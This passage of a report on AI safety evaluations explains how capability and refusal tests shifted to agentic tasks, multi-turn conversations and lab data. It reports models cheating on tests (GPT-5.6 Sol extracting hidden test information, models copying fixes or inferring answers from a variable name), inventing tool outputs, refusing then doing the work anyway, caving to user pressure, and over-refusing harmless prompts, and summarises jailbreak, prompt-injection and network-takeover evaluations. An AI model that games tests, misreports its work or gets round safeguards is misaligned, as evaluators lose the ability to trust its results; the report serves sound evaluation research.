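| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
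| Human experts | 0.55 | not tested | 0.86 | 0.70 |

Writing a plan and naming a suitable program are close to what a question set tests. On a written exam, GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, would have looked like the strongest model in the group. It wrote the best plans and did best at identifying the parts of the protein that have to stay unchanged, but it scored zero on running the program. It apparently made little use of tools to identify those parts, and Cai and colleagues suspect that it was reciting its training data.

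Some models failed because they stopped too soon. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2 often ended a task without using any tool or following up on their plan. In the runs where DeepSeek kept going, its average score for running the program was 0.97, compared with 0.29 over all runs. Many models also sometimes invented a tool's output instead of running the tool. Only Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro never did this.

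The human experts, 11 researchers with PhDs or equivalent experience, did worse than most of the models at planning but matched or beat all of them at running the program. Those who had used such programs before averaged 0.94 on running one. The experts had only an hour to plan, which may explain some of their low planning score. Still, a test of only planning questions would have made the models look further ahead of experts than they were.

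Even the best agents were far from reliable over the whole job. Gemini 3 Pro was the only model to score perfectly at least once on each of the eight execution tasks. Cai and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's success rates on the eight tasks to estimate its chance of completing all of them. For Gemini 3 Pro, that gives 1 × 1 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 1 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.6, or about 2.7%. The estimate is rough because each rate comes from ten runs, and it leaves out installing the programs, which Cai and colleagues did in advance.

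### The same models on questions and tasks

*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a study for RAND by Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), tested seven models on both questions and hands-on tasks. The 61 questions asked which biological program suits a particular job. Of these, 32 described only a function, such as designing a protein, and 29 described a realistic project with some potential for harm. Each question came in a multiple-choice format with 53 programs, which makes guessing almost useless, and in an open-ended format. The models could search the web in both.

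Many models scored near 80% or higher on the plain questions, but scores fell to between roughly 30% and 70% on the project questions. Refusals explain part of the drop, but models that answered nearly everything also did worse. Lee and colleagues wrote the two sets separately, so the project questions may simply have been harder.

For the hands-on part, the agents had to work with the published code of two programs. EVEscape predicts which mutations might help a virus escape the immune system, and the agents had to reproduce results from the paper that introduced it. ESM3 designs proteins, and the agents had to use it to redesign either a harmless fluorescent protein or an influenza virus protein. Each model made ten attempts at each version of a task.

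Most agents navigated the code and chose a sensible approach, but a single mistake often made them fail. On the fluorescent protein task, Claude Opus 4.7 overlooked gaps in the file describing the protein, so its designs had the wrong length. GPT-5.5 submitted designs that started with the wrong building block, although the error was visible in its own output. Grok 4.3 often abandoned the task when it found that its computer had no graphics processor, even though it had been told in its instructions that the computer was sufficient.

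In all three cases, the agent had the information it needed and didn't act on it. Lee and colleagues thought that a person who checked the work and asked questions could have prevented many of the failures. The attempts allowed no conversation, so the tasks may understate what someone could do with the model.

It was also hard to predict what would help an agent. Lee and colleagues wrote several versions of each prompt, with increasing amounts of biological information. Extra detail helped with the fluorescent protein, but agents did worse on the influenza protein as the prompts became more detailed, possibly because the added details distracted them from a second database they needed.

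Lee and colleagues argue that knowledge tests are generally a poor guide to risk, although questions about practical work can improve them. Their results show that a model can name the right program and still fail to use it. But the results can't show precisely how well the questions predict the tasks. Scores on the plain questions were too close together to rank the models. Most of the tasks involving virus proteins also revealed little about the skill of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, because the models declined the work or a content filter stopped them.

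By a rough calculation from the ABLE table, the correlation across its seven models between scores for writing a plan and for running the program is 0.13 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). Leaving out the runs in which Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2 stopped early raises it to 0.54. With only seven models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about a fifth of the time. Knowledge may well matter for running the program, but whether a model keeps working seems to matter too, and a written plan can't show that.

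SecureBio also tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which had outscored almost every expert on the knowledge sets. SecureBio reported that the model matched or beat GPT-5.4 on every ABC-Bench task but set no record on any of them. Its biological reasoning was strong, but it sometimes made simple errors, such as submitting a program with faulty indentation. Liu and colleagues had corrected such errors in the human experts' programs before scoring them.

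GPT-5.5 refused most of the ABLE tasks, so SecureBio could conclude little about its skill on them. However, the model sometimes declined a task, proposed a safer alternative and then did work that partly or fully solved the original task. A grader who saw only the opening sentence would have recorded a refusal.

High scores on questions seem to go with competent work on tasks, at least for the strongest models, but they poorly predict which model will do best or how often it will finish a task.

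### From questions about hacking to a whole network

A harmless question in the style of WMDP's cybersecurity set might ask which of four programs lists the devices on a network. A hacker would also have to decide when to run the program, interpret its output and choose which device to examine first.

Evaluators of hacking ability moved away from question sets early. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023. OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reproduces AISI's account of how its tests changed from probing models in chat to capture-the-flag puzzles, and then to simulated attacks with many steps.

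One of these simulations, The Last Ones, is a copy of a company network that a model has to take over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model explores the network, breaks into machines, steals login details and moves from one machine to the next until it can take data from a protected database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the model works in a standard agent scaffold with common hacking tools and can process up to 100 million tokens (word fragments). No model can process that much text at once, so the scaffold condenses earlier work along the way.

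Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps, as The Decoder reported in April 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish all 32, in three of ten attempts. In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulation, an attack on an industrial control system that no model had solved before, in three of ten.

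The rise from three to six could be chance. By Fisher's exact test, two equally good models would show a rise at least that large about 18% of the time. The second simulation is evidence that the improvement is real.

A model needs to be very reliable at each step to finish the attack. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, finishing 30% of the time would require a success rate of 96.3% per step, and finishing 60% of the time would require 98.4%. On a question set, two models with those scores would look almost the same. The steps probably aren't equally hard, though. In its seven failed attempts, the first version of Mythos Preview completed about 18 steps on average, while about 12 would be expected if the steps were equally hard. This suggests that a few difficult steps late in the attack stopped the model.

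Hands-on puzzles can also overstate ability if they test one skill at a time. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level puzzles, but Mythos Preview has since solved them 73% of the time. AISI noted that the puzzles still test skills only in isolation, while a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines.

GPT-5.5 showed a similar gap. OpenAI reported that it solved 66.7% of AISI's expert-level tasks with one attempt and 90.5% with five, but finished The Last Ones in only one of ten attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* later reported three in ten, which may come from a different version of the model or a new set of attempts. The security firm Irregular found that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 98% of attempts at isolated network attacks but only 26% at longer scenarios, up from 9% for GPT-5.4.

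Single-turn questions also can't measure a model's persistence in attacking, which OpenAI credited for GPT-5.5's improvement over GPT-5.4 on its own set of 15 simulated networks. GPT-5.5 passed 14 of them and GPT-5.4 passed 11, where passing a network meant succeeding at least once in 16 trials. This pass mark is lenient, since a model with only a 5% chance of success per trial would still pass 56% of the time. A pass therefore shows that a model can succeed, but not how reliably.

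AISI's simulations are easier than a real attack because the model starts with access to a small network that nobody is defending. From GPT-5.5's result, AISI concluded that the model might be able to attack small, poorly protected company networks without help once someone had gained access. But AISI also found that performance kept improving up to the 100-million-token limit, so a higher limit might have produced better results.

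### Why biology kept its questions

For GPT-5.5, OpenAI listed four main tests of hacking ability, all hands-on. The model has to solve professional capture-the-flag puzzles, break into copies of real web applications, attack the simulated networks, and look for unknown flaws in widely used software. Of the seven tests on OpenAI's biology list, four are the static tests it uses for the High level, and a fifth measures knowledge of biochemistry. In a sixth, the model gets a computer and a browser and has to identify which of five designed proteins binds to its target. GPT-5.5 had minimal ability to do so.

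The difference mostly comes from what evaluators can copy. A web application is software, so an evaluator can run an identical copy in an isolated environment, called a sandbox, and let the model attack it with the same actions it would use against the real application. Nobody gets hurt as long as the isolation holds. A program can check whether the attack worked, restore the copy and start again, so 16 trials take little more than computing time.

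Nobody can make a working copy of a cell or a virus in software, so someone has to make a biological design in a laboratory to find out whether it works. This takes skilled staff, materials and often weeks. If the design is dangerous, a successful test also creates the danger that the evaluators want to prevent. Cai and colleagues left out laboratory work partly for this reason, and Lee and colleagues did not check whether any of the proteins in their study would function. Agentic tests in biology therefore tend to stop at a computer file. ABLE scores a finished design partly with other prediction programs, which can be wrong.

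Evaluators can partly get around this by using harmless stand-ins, as the Active Site trial did. Laboratory robots may also let agentic tests cover more of biology, because they turn manual work into code that software can check. This allowed Liu and colleagues to include a robot task in ABC-Bench. But the simulator only checks whether the program gives the robot sensible instructions, and showing that the DNA had joined correctly required a real laboratory.

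In OpenAI's test on widely used software, GPT-5.5 worked for days at a time and found promising flaws, including some that gave it partial control over a program, but it never turned them into a complete working attack. OpenAI said the model's main weakness was judging which flaws deserved more effort. It counted the result as evidence that GPT-5.5 was at the High level in hacking but below Critical. Comparable evidence in biology would require a model or its user to attempt the work in a laboratory.

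## Did fixed-prompt tests of refusal lose ground for the same reasons?

The tests described so far measure what a model can do. Developers also test whether a model refuses harmful requests. A model that outscores every virologist may refuse to discuss dangerous viruses, while a weak model may try to answer anything. Companies use capability tests to choose safeguards, and refusal tests check one of those safeguards.

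Most refusal tests began as static tests, and since late 2025 developers have replaced or retired many of them. They usually gave saturation as the reason, as they did for knowledge tests. But developers want near-perfect refusal scores, and the next version of a model can score lower, so a saturated refusal test can still be worth running.

### How a refusal test works

Evaluators write two sets of prompts. One contains requests the model should refuse, such as writing an email that would trick a neighbour into revealing a bank password. The other contains harmless requests on the same subjects, such as explaining how to recognise an email like that. Without the second set, a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything. Another model grades each reply.

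Anthropic's test for Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, covers 16 areas of its usage policy in seven languages. The model gave a harmless response to 97.98% of the harmful prompts and refused 0.36% of the harmless ones. Both flat refusals and replies that steer the user towards something safe count as harmless. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduced a public index of refusal tests in December, combines the two rates into one score and gives refusals more weight.

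Small changes to the test can shift a model's score by more than the difference between models. Anthropic reported a harmless response rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 of 98.87% in November 2025 and 97.95% in February 2026, after adding new prompts and Hindi to the test. That drop is larger than the gap between Opus 4.1 (99.14%) and Opus 4.5 (99.78%) in the November test. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic also switched to a stricter grading model, which caught moderate violations that the old one might have passed.

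### OpenAI's harder sets

OpenAI used to report how often its models produced disallowed content on tests it called Standard evaluations. When these became "relatively saturated", OpenAI introduced Production Benchmarks, a set of conversations resembling difficult examples from real use. It built them around cases its existing models were not yet handling well.

In April 2026, GPT-5.5 avoided disallowed content in 82.2% of the harassment cases and 84.6% of the violence cases, which leaves room for later models to improve. Other categories had little room for improvement from the start, since GPT-5.1 had already scored 99% on non-violent crime and 100% on extremism.

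The new sets also had a problem similar to a wrong answer key. GPT-5.5 scored 86.8% on hate speech, down from 94.3% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI found that the low score came from requests to translate text containing disallowed content, and its policies allow such translation.

OpenAI picked cases that models handled badly, so the scores are a poor guide to how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. To estimate that rate, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 write new final replies to a sample of real conversations. It estimated that about 0.056% of replies might violate its harassment policy, while the model failed 17.8% of the harassment cases in the Production Benchmarks. The two figures measure different things because most real conversations have nothing to do with harassment.

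OpenAI also changed how it tests for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusal training. Its earlier test was based on StrongReject, a benchmark in which a model grades replies to harmful requests against a rubric. Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced that test with conversations in which the attacker can adapt to the model's answers. It described the new test as harder and more realistic, and did not say that models had saturated the old one.

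Saturation was the stated reason for dropping two sets of prompt injections, which try to redirect an agent through instructions planted in material it reads. The replacement, which uses an automated attacker, is nearing saturation too. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23%. On a related test of whether users can override a developer's instructions, Astra reached 99.99%, and OpenAI already calls that test saturated.

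On a refusal test, a gain from 96.23% to 99.79% means that the failure rate fell by a factor of 18, and failures are what an attacker looks for. The same gain on a knowledge test would hardly matter. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes safety results for many companies' models, reports a 5.7% chance that a single attempt at getting help with chemical weapons breaks the safeguards of Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have a 44% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 10% for a model with a 1% chance per attempt.

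### Anthropic's attempt to write harder prompts

In November 2025, Anthropic described its single-prompt refusal tests as "nearing saturation". For Claude Opus 4.6, released the following February, it tried supplementing its 6,000 handwritten prompts with 140,000 harder, generated ones, half of them harmful. Anthropic made the bad intent in the harmful prompts less explicit and added elaborate justifications to the harmless ones.

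The harmful half of the newer set barely helped. Opus 4.6 gave a harmless response 99.18% of the time, compared with 99.64% on the original set. Opus 4.5 scored 99.28% on the newer set. The difference between the two models, about 70 replies in 70,000, was statistically significant because the set was so large, but Anthropic's reviewers found no meaningful difference in safety.

The harmless half did separate some models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 8.50% of the new harmless prompts, compared with 0.09% of the originals, because it often took a detailed justification as a sign of deception. Opus 4.6 refused 0.04%, so the new harmless prompts were already saturated for the newest model when Anthropic introduced them.

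Anthropic had retired the harder sets by the time it released Opus 4.8, saying they added little information to the original ones. Its policy experts keep updating the handwritten prompts instead. OpenAI may have had more success because it started from cases its models were getting wrong, whereas Anthropic generated variations on requests its models already handled well.

### From one prompt to a conversation

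Both companies put more effort into multi-turn tests. In Anthropic's tests, experts specify a simulated user's aims, tactics and personality, and a Claude model plays the user. The tested model passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout the conversation. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic used 93 test cases of up to 15 turns and ran each ten times.

Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 were less than one point apart on single prompts, but Opus 4.1 failed 22% of the conversations about deadly weapons and Opus 4.5 failed 5%. The gap between the two kinds of test was wider still in Anthropic's later results on suicide and self-harm, for models without the safety instructions that Anthropic adds in its own app:

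| Model | Harmless responses to single prompts | Conversations handled appropriately |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.05% | 58% (±14) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99.34% | 44% (±14) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 99.78% | 54% (±14) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.67% | 70% (±13) |

Opus 4.8 came last on single prompts and second on conversations, although the margins of error are too wide to rank the models with confidence. The single-prompt scores also would not have shown that every model mishandled at least three in ten conversations.

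A conversation gives a model more chances to fail, but this explains only part of the gap. If Opus 4.8 had an independent 99.05% chance of replying safely at each turn, it would get through 15 turns without a mistake 87% of the time, but the actual figure was 58%. Some of the difference may come from stricter grading, since a conversation has to be appropriate, while a single reply only has to be harmless.

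The rest probably comes from the conversation itself. In a few conversations about influence operations, Opus 4.8 correctly refused at first, then gave in to sustained pressure from the user and described its earlier caution as excessive. A test that ended after the first reply would have counted each of these as a correct refusal.

Some dangers also can't be captured in a single prompt. In OpenAI's tests on self-harm and violence, typically no single message reveals what the user intends, so the model has to work it out from the whole exchange. A fixed script of several messages only partly solves this, because the simulated user can't react to what the model says. OpenAI's newer mental health tests let the conversation develop and check every reply instead of only the last.

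### When the model has tools

A model with tools can do harm through its actions even if its final message sounds responsible, as when GPT-5.5 declined biology tasks and then did at least part of them. OpenAI's agentic tests for Astra therefore grade the model's actions as well as its final response.

Researchers had started to study this separately by 2024, when Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues published AgentHarm, a benchmark of how harmful language-model agents are. *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 systems, including "deep research" agents that search the web and write reports, on 2,400 hazardous scientific questions and 600 harmless ones written with the help of language models.

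OpenAI's o3 refused 82.2% of the hazardous questions as an ordinary chat model, but o3 Deep Research refused only 45.0%. DeepSeek-R1's refusal rate fell from 53.7% to 12.1% when it ran inside an open-source research agent. Both models also stopped refusing harmless questions as research agents, so the agents may have been more likely to finish any task, hazardous or not.

The effect varied. Google's research agent declined slightly more of the hazardous questions than Gemini 3.1 Pro (63.1% against 58.0%), but the answers it gave were more harmful. The comparisons are rough, because o3 Deep Research may differ from o3 in its training as well as its tools, and a single model graded all the answers.

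The study also found that a model's refusal rate is a poor guide to how harmful its answers are when it does answer. On a scale that runs up to 5, o3's answers averaged 3.37, among the most harmful of the chat models. GPT-5.4 declined only 18.8% of the questions, but its answers averaged 1.78, the lowest of any chat model. With refusals counted as zero harm, o3 still came out safer, at 0.60 against 1.44 for GPT-5.4. That advantage depends on o3's refusals holding up, and o3 Deep Research averaged 1.60 on the same measure.

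### What stayed

A saturated refusal test can still detect a model getting worse. Models rarely lose knowledge from one release to the next, so a knowledge test that every model passes can detect little, but refusal depends on training choices that developers revise each time. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful prompts somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It did about as well as Mythos 5 in conversations, so the single-prompt test, supposedly the easier one, detected a regression that the conversation test largely missed. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, quoted in newsletter writer thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also reported regressions in jailbreak resistance.

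OpenAI kept a fixed set of jailbreak prompts on biology, violence and hacking for GPT-6 Astra alongside its multi-turn test. It generated the prompts with attacker models instructed to get past earlier GPT models, so older models score lower by design. Their scores are a poor guide to how much Astra has improved.

Refusal tests can be contaminated in a different way. OpenAI trains its models to resist automated attackers, and a model might learn to recognise one attacker's style without becoming more resistant in general. OpenAI therefore took half the test prompts from an attacker it had not used to generate training data, much as FutureHouse held back part of LAB-Bench. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for the same reason.

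Fixed prompts also still separate models well in industry-wide comparisons. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a set of 542 prompts written by 15 specialists. Of these, 249 cover the most dangerous information, which models should refuse to give anyone, and 149 cover research that could be misused, which they should discuss only with verified researchers. The other 144 are harmless, though some are borderline.

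SecureBio ran the set on 52 models from ten developers. The least cautious model refused under 10% of the prompts it should have refused, and the most cautious refused almost all of them. No open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) refused even half. Scores varied much less on the harmless prompts. Most models answered nearly all of them, and the lowest score was 75%.

Scores on the first group vary widely partly because developers disagree about how much dual-use biology the public should be able to ask about. A low score can mean that a model follows a looser policy than SecureBio's, not that its training failed. But some of the most dangerous prompts are presumably off-limits under every developer's policy, and a model that refuses under 10% of the whole group must be answering many of those too.

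Because the prompts stay the same, SecureBio could also track changes in companies' safeguards. Over three months, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals on the dangerous prompts rose by almost 30% after Google added refusals in its API, the interface developers use to reach the model. Its answers to harmless prompts didn't suffer. GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 became less cautious over the same period.

SecureBio has not yet tested these refusals against jailbreaks, so a high score on BioTIER shows only that a model declines when someone asks directly. A low score is more conclusive, because it shows that users can get answers without a jailbreak. On a knowledge test, by contrast, a low score is reassuring.

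## Do the tests that replaced them have the same faults?

Agentic tasks, laboratory data and human trials have replaced question sets for much of this testing, but they have similar faults. The automated attacker that replaced OpenAI's fixed prompt-injection tests is also nearly saturated. The question format therefore can't be the only cause of the faults that persist in the newer tests.

### Hands-on tests fill up too

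In 2024, o1 solved 13% of OpenAI's professional-level capture-the-flag puzzles. By April 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 had saturated its professional-level set, and the company did not run the test on GPT-5.5 Pro. The scoring rule probably made this happen sooner. A puzzle counts as solved if at least one of 12 attempts works, so a model with a one-in-five chance of solving each puzzle on any attempt would still score about 93%.

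For Astra, OpenAI turned to harder benchmarks, but the model immediately scored at or near the maximum on some of them. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in a browser component and measures how far it gets towards a working attack on each. Astra scored 100%, even with the least reasoning OpenAI tried. In SRE-Bench, a model has to work out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code. Astra solved 99.2% of the problems within four attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%. SRE-Bench separated those two models clearly, but Astra's score is too close to the maximum for the benchmark to show much improvement in its successor.

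Other tests still have room for higher scores. Astra broke into 10 of the 22 targets in OpenAI's Sandbox Bench, while Sol broke into one. On a suite of 226 challenges from the security firm Irregular, Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports ability on a scale with no maximum. METR pays skilled people to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits an S-shaped curve to the results, like the one in item response theory but with the time a person needs in place of difficulty. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

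The scale has no maximum, but METR has a limited number of long tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, of which 31 take people eight hours or longer. In May, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. Once a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, METR has to extrapolate beyond its data, and a few results can change the estimate substantially.

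METR runs each task six times, but extra runs would hardly make its results more precise. On tasks of about the length of GPT-5's time horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a newer model showed the same pattern on the 31 long tasks, and its mixed results were like coin flips, its success rate on those tasks would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way. Running each task a thousand times would narrow that by less than a point, because the uncertainty comes mostly from having so few tasks.

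The human times are also uncertain. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting them might cut frontier models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut.

In November, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents METR's update, still describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

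### Leaks and broken tasks

An agentic task doesn't offer a list of answers, but the software around it can still reveal information about the answer. In a test that OpenAI once used for the Critical level in biology, exactly one of five designed proteins always bound to the target, but OpenAI did not tell the model this. Some interim versions of its models inferred it from a variable name in the test environment that included "single_true".

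There are 31 possible answers to which of the five proteins bind, so a blind guess succeeds about 3% of the time, rising to 20% if only one is known to bind. OpenAI gave its past threshold as 30%. The leak evidently didn't help the final models much, since Astra scored 0% and Sol 7.6%, but it contributed to OpenAI's decision to retire the test.

OpenAI found much larger problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of fixing bugs in real software. It has 500 bugs from open-source projects, all of which the developers have already fixed. A model passes if its code passes hidden tests taken from the developers' fix. Coding benchmarks also matter for safety because OpenAI tracks coding skills under its Preparedness Framework.

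Three engineers reviewed every problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of the 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of these had serious flaws. The most common flaw was that the hidden tests required details missing from the problem description, such as a particular function name, and so rejected working code.

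That makes 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the whole set. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%. The best score had reached 80.9%, after rising only six points in six months. Much of the slowdown may have come from the test rather than from models' coding skills levelling off. The ceiling could be lower still, because OpenAI didn't review the other 362 problems.

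Contamination, by contrast, raised scores. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact problem text for some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which account for six points on a 500-problem test. The leaks Anthropic found on BrowseComp changed the score by a quarter of a point.

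OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer test with longer tasks, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher put the share at 27.4%, and a separate review by software engineers put it at 34.1%.

The best pass rate on those tasks had nevertheless risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, a model can earn at most 72.6 points from the sound ones, so at least 7.7 points came from broken tasks. If the engineers are right, at least 14.4 did. This was partly because some broken tasks have tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix. Some models also cheated. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis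 had already dropped the benchmark because models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

Broken tasks are more dangerous than guessable questions when evaluators want to rule out a dangerous capability, because an impossible task lowers scores however capable the model is. In April 2026, OpenAI's evidence that GPT-5.5 was below the High level in AI self-improvement included a test of 20 problems that had each taken an OpenAI team more than a day to solve. The best of the three models it compared scored 5.8%. By September, OpenAI had dropped the test, partly because some of the problems weren't solvable under test conditions. OpenAI had other evidence for its conclusion, but the reassuringly low score was partly the result of a fault in the test.

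Graders can also put an artificial ceiling on scores. This happened with SEC-bench Pro, in which models look for security flaws in browser components, because the public grader couldn't reliably tell whether a model had found the intended flaw. OpenAI fixed this by having another agent check each solution.

### When a model cheats

An agent can also cheat on the test. In June 2026, METR (2026) detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any public model it had evaluated with the same kind of scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods the task forbids, to get a better result. On one task, Sol included code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

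METR's estimate of the model's 50% time horizon depends almost entirely on how it scores these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none reported |

Evaluators have the same three options for refused questions, but the choice matters far more for cheating attempts, because it changes Sol's time horizon by a factor of more than 20. The few long tasks have a large influence on the estimate, and when METR left out the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

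Counting cheating as failure probably understates Sol's ability, since a model that took a shortcut might have been able to finish the task honestly. Counting it as success overstates the model's skill at the task, though breaking into hidden parts of a test environment is itself a worrying skill. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, so two evaluators using the same tasks could get different results.

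METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR is an independent evaluator, but it had to rely partly on OpenAI's own numbers because its main test no longer produced a clear result.

### Refusing and helping in the same attempt

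Refusals are harder to score on a long task than on a single question, because a model can decline a task and then do part of it, as GPT-5.5 did on ABLE. SecureBio found a stated refusal in every run of the planning task, so excluding refused attempts, its usual method, left nothing to score. Counting refusals as correct, as OpenAI does for question sets, would give a perfect score to an agent that refused every task and did no work.

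GPT-5.5 also fully or partly refused the ABC-Bench task on avoiding DNA suppliers' checks in 23% of its attempts, but it typically submitted a partly correct answer anyway.

If the developer supplies a version without refusal training, testing that version solves most of this problem for tasks, as it does for questions. OpenAI gave SecureBio such a version of Astra, and SecureBio compared it with the equivalent version of Sol on a harder test of avoiding the same checks. The two scored almost the same, 0.728 and 0.726.

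### Tests built on real experiments

The four laboratory-prediction tests that OpenAI used to judge Astra against the Critical level avoid several faults of question sets. Their correct answers come from measurements instead of specialists' opinions, and contamination is unlikely because most of the data are unpublished.

| What the model predicts | Indicative threshold | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
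| How well variants of a virus used in gene therapy assemble (rank correlation) | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How single changes affect the function of a human protein (share of variation explained) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| How well bat coronaviruses enter cells with different mammals' receptors (composite score) | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations appear as bacterial viruses and small DNA rings evolve together (error, so lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

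OpenAI called the thresholds for all four tests preliminary and wrote that three of them were difficult to set. It based those three on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and also used a simple statistical baseline for the last of them. OpenAI reports expert baselines for its question sets but none for these predictions, so the thresholds rest largely on judgements about how accurate a model would have to be to cause concern.

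OpenAI's accounts of its older thresholds also differ. In April 2026, it gave thresholds of 50% for the protein-binding test and 80% for the DNA-design test. In September, it wrote that they had been 30% and 90%. Models scored far below all of these figures, so the difference didn't affect any decision. But a model that scored 40% on protein binding would have been below the April threshold and above the September one.

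OpenAI retired the DNA design test because another AI model judged the designs, with no laboratory check of whether they worked. Over time, it would become harder to tell whether a new model was better at biology or was copying the judge's mistakes. Using experimental data solves that problem but requires doing the experiments first.

The experiments are also deliberately remote from weapons. One uses viruses that infect bacteria, and the coronavirus study used particles that couldn't reproduce. OpenAI calls these tasks proxies for more dangerous design work. It argues that a low score on the human protein task may indicate limited Critical capability, because the task is more constrained than designing something new. Evaluators have long made the same argument for question sets, and in both cases a high score wouldn't show that a model could design anything dangerous.

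Even a perfect score can leave doubt about whether an answer would work in practice. On the harder test of avoiding DNA suppliers' checks, Astra produced the first answer SecureBio had seen that earned full credit, but SecureBio's experts were unsure it would work and had concerns about its efficiency and reliability.

Software tests have a similar gap, although they need no laboratory. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic checks score it. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that automatic grading favours clear-cut tasks, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show models handling much shorter tasks in real work than METR's chart suggests. Naam's comparison is disputable, because results from real work depend on how people use the model as well as on its ability.

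METR's November results support part of Naam's argument. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In a January note, METR (2026) also reported that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer tasks than for software, and put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. A long horizon for software is therefore weak evidence about laboratory work.

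### The limits of trials with people

Uplift trials come closest to measuring harm, but their tasks can also be too easy or too hard. A participant's result, like the answer to a test question, is most informative when the chance of success is about half. Very few people finished the core sequence in the Active Site trial, and most people in the Los Alamos pilot finished even without AI, so neither trial could easily detect a gain from AI.

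Making a hard trial more informative takes many more people. By the usual formula, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6% to 12% needs about 350 people in each group, or 700 in total, which is more than four times as many as Active Site recruited. If they all attended every session open to Active Site's participants, they would spend about 110,000 hours in the laboratory.

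An easier task would need fewer people, but detecting a rise from 50% to 65% would still take about 170 per group, more than twice the size of Active Site's groups. A task that half of novices can finish would also probably cover only a small part of what an attacker has to do, so evaluators would have to assume that success on that part predicts success on the whole, as they do with question sets.

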